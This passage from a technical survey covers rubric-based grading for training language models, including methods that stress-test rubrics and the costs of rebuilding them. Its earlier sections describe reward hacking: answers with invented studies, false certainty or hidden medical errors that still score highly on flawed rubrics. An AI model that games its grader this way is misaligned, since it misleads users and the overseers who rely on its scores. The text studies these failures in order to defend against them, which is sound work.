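Missing merits were rare, which suggests that anyone revising a saturated rubric should look for unpenalised errors before adding new merits to reward. About four fifths of the criteria that RRI added in the 9B run do reward merits, but requiring a correct statement can serve the same purpose as penalising the wrong one.

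Revising rubrics automatically is risky because 17% of the pairs were incorrect. In those cases, the rubric didn't need to be changed to favour the preferred answer. The share was 24% in the runs on legal, financial and scientific tasks. The other shares are approximate, because many exploits had more than one cause and no expert checked how they were sorted.

A criterion meant to test rigour can reward fabricated citations. One rubric required named studies with sample sizes on a question that no trial had addressed. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, and one that stated there were no trials scored 0.14.

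### Confirming that a defect matters

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a rubric as successful only if the attacking answer earns full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a defect that substantially lowers the answer's quality. In one example, an answer earns full marks for naming Paris as the capital of France, even though it places the city in Asia. After a successful attack, a model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

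Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. Average accuracy was 77.1% with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Ties counted as half correct, so breaking them at random wouldn't have raised accuracy. The rubrics also stayed about the same length. On one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

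Writing a bad answer and confirming its defect both seem to matter. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. It was 72.8% when the attacker wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect and the quality judge didn't check it.

Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method from *Chasing the Tail* had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% vs. 39.6%), but a lower one after correction for length (31.9% vs. 33.6%). RubricArmor's gains are therefore less likely to come from padding. Its weak point is that the quality judge is a language model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

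Rubricon uses a similar step called negative probing. A model writes deliberately weak answers with defects that the rubric may not cover. A reviewer who sees the task and the answer, but not the rubric, lists the defects. A model then writes new criteria for any defects the rubric doesn't cover. Rubricon also removes a criterion if a weak model's responses meet it at a rate more than 10 percentage points higher than a strong model's.

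Tkachenko and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of eight models' responses with rankings from expert-written rubrics. Negative probing raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain from any step in the first round. Earlier steps that filled gaps and checked coverage of the prompt had added nothing. After two full rounds, the correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the best competing method. Training on Rubricon's rubrics also led to a HealthBench score about 3 points higher than training on RRD's. But a correlation of 0.428 is still weak, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the rubrics.

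### Questions the evidence can't answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on questions where an honest response has to say that the evidence doesn't support an answer. The benchmark has 169 such tasks and 48 answerable ones for comparison. Each unanswerable task comes with a set of documents and a certificate stating what an honest answer may and may not claim.

A model writes a rubric from the question and documents without seeing the certificate. An attacker then writes an answer intended to score highly on the rubric. The rubric counts as exploited if that answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer.

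One task requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but its documents report no prevention trials. One rubric criterion gave full credit for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as proof that the drug had no effect. An answer with this figure scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Attackers exploited rubrics written by eleven models on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 especially hard tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Those rates are inflated because Qin and colleagues selected tasks on which earlier rubrics had failed. When three of the models wrote fresh rubrics, their rates fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Attackers exploited none of the 45 rubrics based on the certificates, so a rubric can resist these attacks if its writer knows what an honest answer looks like.

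An instruction to reward faithful use of evidence only partly reduced exploitation. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49% for the three models that Qin and colleagues tested.

The measured rates also depend heavily on the model that checks answers against the certificates. For one fixed set of rubrics and answers, changing only this model moved the rate from 33.3% to 75.6%, so a written standard of honesty still leaves a lot to interpretation.

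### Agreement among graders

Clarifying an ambiguous criterion can make graders agree on the wrong reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models apply rubrics for news summaries, dialogue and medical conversations. Another model, without access to human ratings, then clarified the clauses on which the five disagreed most.

On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the graders from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The graders' agreement with experts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.501 before and 0.494 after. Clarifying other clauses left agreement among the graders almost unchanged, so the increase depended on which clauses were clarified.

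The clarifications didn't detectably improve either kind of agreement on HealthBench, where they changed only 5 of 34 general criteria. Results on dialogue were also inconclusive.

An editor who sees only a disputed clause can't know which reading the experts intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among models to find unclear clauses, and using human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

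### Medical errors that don't change the score

A rubric can also fail to separate responses when the difference matters a great deal. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single medical error into otherwise unchanged responses and graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The errors covered 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

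Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original response scored higher than the altered one, counting each tie as half a win. A rubric that missed the errors would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. HealthBench Professional's much shorter rubrics had fewer chances to cover the altered fact.

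Rubrics caught errors better when a criterion named the fact that the error changed, but an expert can't list every dose that a response might get wrong. Rubrics often covered treatment errors, yet wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they caught least well, even though reviewers strongly agreed that these matter.

Trivial criteria do more harm when responses tie on the existing rubric. If a response that recommends a dangerous dose ties with a safe one, and only the dangerous one meets a new criterion about length, training will reinforce the dangerous response.

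Checking claims against search results may catch some of these errors. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 tied pairs, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of them. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original responses. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, but deducting points for every flag would probably penalize many correct statements.

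### Where experts have to decide

Models can find differences between responses, write exploits and check whether a criterion favours one answer over another. They are less reliable at deciding whether a difference matters. Experts still have to make that judgment and choose the right reading of an ambiguous criterion.

Experts could test validity more directly by reversing Farrow and colleagues' design. An editor takes a strong response and adds only what the new criterion requires. An expert who hasn't seen the criterion then chooses between the two versions. Because nothing else differs, the choice shows whether the addition improves the response. Testing a kind of criterion that recurs across prompts requires many pairs. If experts preferred the edited version in 36 of 60 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 48% to 72%, so the preference could still be due to chance.

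The criteria to check first are those that produce all the spread in a group's scores, because GRPO gives them full weight however few points they carry. Experts won't always agree about these criteria. In the study of medical errors, two reviewers agreed on whether an error would change diagnosis or treatment in only 69.2% of pairs. If experts can't agree that a difference matters, leaving the responses tied is safer than risking a reward for the worse one.

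## What each method costs

Restoring headroom takes expert hours, data and model calls, which are requests to a language model to write a response, grade it or revise a rubric. Selecting from an existing pool saves expert hours but discards the prompts, rubrics and failed attempts that don't make the final set. Having models revise the criteria also saves expert hours but takes more calls.

### Ranking a pool

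To find the hard prompts in a pool, researchers have to run models on every prompt and grade the responses, even for prompts they will drop. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues ran 20 models three times on 1,100 questions, producing 66,000 responses. The rubrics contain 19,356 criteria, so grading required about 1.16 million verdicts. That many verdicts takes 66,000 grader calls if each call covers a whole rubric, or about 1.16 million if each covers one criterion. The hard subset left out 550 of the questions and their expert-written rubrics.

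HealthBench is larger. Zheng and colleagues report 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, so a panel like PRBench's would need 300,000 responses and 2.9 million verdicts. HealthBench Hard leaves out 4,000 of the conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance and realism before physicians wrote any rubrics. Dropping a conversation at that stage wasted the model calls that generated it, but no rubric-writing time. Selecting by rubric score can't save expert time this way, because experts must write the rubrics before anyone can compute the scores.

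HealthBench Professional has the most extreme ratio of candidates to tasks kept. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), it kept 525 of 15,079 real conversations with clinicians, or one in 29. If each conversation took a clinician 10 minutes, each task kept would have required 4.8 hours of conversation, not counting the time spent writing rubrics.

Selecting for difficulty explains little of the ratio of candidates to tasks kept. Raising the share of hard tasks 3.5-fold requires at least 3.5 candidates per task kept, or about 1,840 for 525 tasks. OpenAI had eight times as many, and also selected for quality and representativeness. The unused conversations may still be useful, for example as the ordinary prompts that protect a policy against forgetting.

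### Failed attempts in adversarial collection

If a model fails one prompt in four, an expert needs four attempts on average to find a failure. If it fails one in twenty, she needs twenty. At 15 minutes per attempt, the average time to find a failure rises from one hour to five. Luck also matters more at low failure rates, since an expert who makes twenty attempts at the lower rate still has a 36% chance of finding nothing.

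Some apparent failures turn out to be faults in the prompt. The expected time per accepted prompt is

hours per prompt = a ÷ (p × c) + v ÷ c + r

where a is the time per attempt, p the chance that the model appears to fail, c the share of apparent failures that a second expert confirms, v the time for that check and r the time to write and review the rubric. Only the a ÷ (p × c) term grows as the model improves. The formula also assumes that the second expert checks the failure before anyone writes a rubric. If the rubric comes first, each rejected prompt wastes a rubric as well.

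Earlier projects give a rough idea of the work involved. In Adversarial NLI, writers needed about 5.5 statements per confirmed model error in the first round and 12.3 in the second, after the model had been retrained once. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts, or about 28 for each of the 2,500 published questions. For MultiChallenge, model-written drafts roughly halved the human time per conversation. Reliable figures for expert pay per accepted prompt are much harder to find.

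Much of the work of writing hard tasks can go unused. The coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had software engineers write change requests, each with its own weighted criteria, for large codebases, and selected the final 100 tasks for difficulty. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final tasks came from only 17 of them.

The project limited wasted work by reviewing a short draft before the engineer built anything. The draft contained the request, the exact code version and a grading plan. After approval, the engineer built the task and ran a leading model on it five times. Five scores of zero led to a further check, because a broken grader produces the same result as a very hard task.

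Tasks like these also cost more in model calls because each one takes many steps. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models five times per task, and the average run took between 37 and 182 steps, depending on the model. At one call per step, the evaluation used about 456,000 calls for 100 tasks, compared with PRBench's 66,000 responses for 1,100 questions.

### Expert hours for writing and revising

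Reported times for expert-written rubrics differ by a factor of almost 100. The highest is from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours to produce, about 28 hours per prompt or 65 minutes per criterion.

Three people worked on each item. One wrote the prompt and rubric, a second gave feedback until they were both satisfied, and a third reviewed the item independently. They used no model-written drafts. The total covers both prompts and rubrics. The writers had strong science or engineering backgrounds and worked on topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each prompt's field.

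Hyperscribe, the note-writing assistant, is at the other end of the range. Its clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes per case, and Shah and colleagues calculate 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or $29.50 at an assumed $100 an hour. These rubrics had a median of only 5 criteria, and the clinicians didn't have to write prompts because the notes were about existing cases.

The figure also depends on which rubrics are counted. The 919 clinician hours produced about 3,100 accepted rubrics, but the final benchmark used only 1,646 of them. If only those are counted, each rubric took 33.5 minutes and cost about $56, or about $112 per case, since each case has two rubrics.

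Actual pay can be much lower than $100 an hour. *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean benchmark of legal questions, paid legal experts about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60 more. Its developers estimated this at 2.5 hours of work, or $30 an hour, roughly four times the Korean minimum wage. At that rate, a ResearchRubrics prompt would cost about $830, compared with about $2,800 at $100 an hour.

#### Model-written rubrics

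A model-written rubric for Hyperscribe cost about 2 cents, less than a thousandth of what a clinician's cost. How well it could replace a clinician's rubric depended on how much headroom remained. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the model's rubrics agreed less well with a clinician's ranking of the notes (a median Kendall's tau of 0.34 to 0.44) than two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.47 to 0.57). For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did.

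Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better model-written rubrics and partly to the ceiling on scores, which lowered agreement between clinicians. But the same model wrote all the rubrics, while the notes had changed. The earlier comparison is more relevant to restoring headroom because its scores weren't yet crowded near the maximum.

Many projects fall between these extremes. In *Xpertbench*, where experts rewrite model-drafted rubrics, senior experts also spot-check about 30% of tasks.

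Having a model elaborate finished criteria can make them worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their expert-written criteria, agreement between the best grader and human judges fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. Short examples inside the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. Expanding the criteria with a model takes little effort, but experts may later have to find out why the grades have become unreliable.

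### Calls when models revise criteria

OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of responses every time a prompt comes up in training. With 1,500 everyday prompts and three passes through the data, this requires

1,500 × 3 × 8 = 36,000 extraction calls

before the removal of duplicates, which adds about 4,500 more. The comparisons also need eight responses per visit from the control policy, or another 36,000.

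New criteria increase the grading load too. Rezaei and colleagues sampled 16 responses per visit, so the grader scored 72,000 responses. With an average of 10.4 human-written criteria, that takes about 750,000 verdicts. Adding eight criteria per rubric raises the total to about 1.32 million, or 77% more. Their grader reads the whole rubric in one call, so the number of calls stays at 72,000, but each call involves more text and more verdicts. A grader that checked one criterion per call would need 576,000 more calls.

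A method that revises only when necessary needs far fewer revision calls. If about 31% of visits triggered a revision, as in RARE, and each revision took one call, 4,500 visits would need about 1,400 calls.

Even automatic revision can depend on human work. To choose a reliable grader, Rezaei and colleagues collected human judgments on 2 to 6 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A developer has to repeat such a check when the grader changes or the new criteria differ greatly from those originally tested.

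### Skipping uninformative criteria

Grading is often wasted on criteria that don't distinguish between responses. In the item response theory experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the policy and dataset. Ordinary GRPO gains nothing from those verdicts, but nobody can identify them until the grader returns them.

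The method tries to predict them. A small network reads the prompt and a criterion, then estimates the criterion's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with the quality of the response. These estimates give the criterion's Fisher information, a measure of how much its verdict should reveal about quality:

information = a² × φ(u)² ÷ [P × (1 − P)]

Here a is the discrimination, u is a × (quality − difficulty), φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and P is the chance that the response meets the criterion. When the discrimination is 1, a criterion provides 0.64 units of information if the response has a 50% chance of meeting it, but only 0.12, about a fifth as much, if the chance is 98%.

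The grader first judges the most informative criterion across the group of responses. The method updates its estimate of each response's quality, picks the next criterion, and continues until it reaches a set budget.

Yazdani and colleagues measured how many criteria they could skip while keeping a 95% correlation with the advantages from full grading. They could skip 21.0% when they chose which criteria to grade by both discrimination and difficulty, 13.0% when they used discrimination alone, and 10.0% when they chose at random.

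Developers can save more if they accept a less exact reward. With half of the criteria graded during training, one method scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading, which reached 73.4%. With full grading, that method reached 74.6%, so halving the grading lowered its score by about a point. Grading a random half of the criteria lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

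Grading half as many criteria reduced grader calls by 49% but shortened each training step by only 24–29%, because the policy still had to generate its responses. The grader in these experiments judged one criterion per call. If a grader read the whole rubric at once, skipping criteria would shorten the text in each call without reducing the number of calls, and choosing criteria one after another would require extra calls.

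Skipping also doesn't fully offset the extra grading from added criteria. If OnlineRubrics could skip 21% of its 18.4 criteria, about 14.5 would remain, still 40% more than the original 10.4. And because nearly every response avoids a rare but dangerous error, a criterion against it has as little expected information as a trivial one, so developers should grade safety criteria every time.

### A budget for 1,000 prompts

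Suppose a developer wants 1,000 training prompts on which the policy has headroom again. The following budget uses round numbers, chosen to be plausible in light of the reported figures:

- An expert hour costs $100 and a model call costs 5 cents. The call price is close to what Shah and colleagues spent per score, about $10,000 for more than 216,000 pairings of a note with a rubric.
- An adversarial attempt takes 15 minutes, as does checking an apparent failure or reviewing a rubric. Writing or revising a rubric takes an hour.
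- A second expert confirms half of the apparent failures.
- The hard subset is the lowest-scoring fifth of 5,000 prompts that already have rubrics, and experts review the rubrics they keep.
- For expert revision, the expert reads four strong responses per prompt.
- For model revision before training, a model makes four rounds of changes using 16 strong responses per prompt, and experts review a tenth of the rubrics.
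- For model revision during training, the developer uses OnlineRubrics for three passes.
- Except in the last case, the policy answers each prompt eight times to confirm that its scores vary. The grader reads a whole rubric per call.

| Route | Expert hours | Model calls | Discarded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset | 250 | 80,000 | 4,000 prompts with rubrics | $29,000 |
| Adversarial collection, model fails 1 in 4 | 3,750 | 24,000 | 7,000 attempts | $376,000 |
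| Adversarial collection, model fails 1 in 20 | 11,750 | 56,000 | 39,000 attempts | $1,178,000 |
| Expert revision | 1,250 | 20,000 | No prompts | $126,000 |
| Model revision before training | 25 | 100,000 | No prompts | $7,500 |
| Model revision during training | 0 | 51,000 | 24,000 criteria, each used for one step | $2,600 plus longer grading calls |

Wherever experts write, their time is most of the cost. One expert hour costs as much as 2,000 calls, so it makes sense to use calls freely to save expert time, for example by sampling a response several more times before asking an expert to check a failure.

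Building the hard subset takes little time only because the pool already exists. Writing 5,000 new prompts at 15 minutes each, plus their rubrics, would take experts 6,500 hours. Under these assumptions, adversarial collection takes less time if the model appears to fail more than about one attempt in ten.

The least certain assumption is that each rubric takes an hour. At the Hyperscribe clinicians' rate of 17.7 minutes per rubric, expert revision would take about 545 hours. At the ResearchRubrics rate, it would take about 28,000 hours and cost $2.8 million, although that rate includes writing the prompts. A developer can get a much better estimate by timing experts on 20 or 30 prompts.

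Rewriting criteria for prompts that the policy has mastered wastes money, however little it costs. The two cheapest routes provide little or no expert judgment about whether a new criterion is valid.

### Costs that recur

Recruiting and training experts, writing the original pool and building the grading software are mostly one-off costs. But each time the policy improves, the developer has to pay again to find out where headroom remains.

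For a hard subset, this means running the new policy on the whole pool, which costs $4,000 in the budget above. Experts review only the prompts they haven't checked before. But the pool doesn't grow, so its lowest-scoring fifth will eventually contain prompts that the policy answers well.

Nearly all the work of adversarial collection has to be repeated at each refresh, and it takes longer each time. If the failure rate falls from one in four to one in ten and then one in twenty, three refreshes take 3,750, 6,750 and 11,750 hours respectively. Three rounds of expert revision would take 3,750 hours in total if each rubric always takes an hour. Later rounds of revision may be quicker if only a few criteria have saturated, or slower if the remaining differences between responses are subtle.

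Having a model revise the rubric before training requires a new set of strong responses, because the old ones may no longer be better than the policy's own. Revising during training costs the same in every run, even when the policy has barely changed. After a rubric is revised, old responses also have to be regraded to keep scores comparable, but this is cheap. Regrading 1,000 responses from each of ten earlier policies would take 10,000 calls and cost $500.

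Hyperscribe shows how a one-off cost can become a recurring one. Shah and colleagues count the 919 clinician hours as a fixed cost and put the recurring cost of generating and scoring notes at about $3,600 per version. At $100 an hour, the clinicians' time was worth $91,900, more than the recurring cost of 25 versions. But the median score had reached about 95% by the fifth version. To keep distinguishing between good versions, the company would need new cases or stricter rubrics long before the twenty-fifth, and would have to pay for clinicians' time again.
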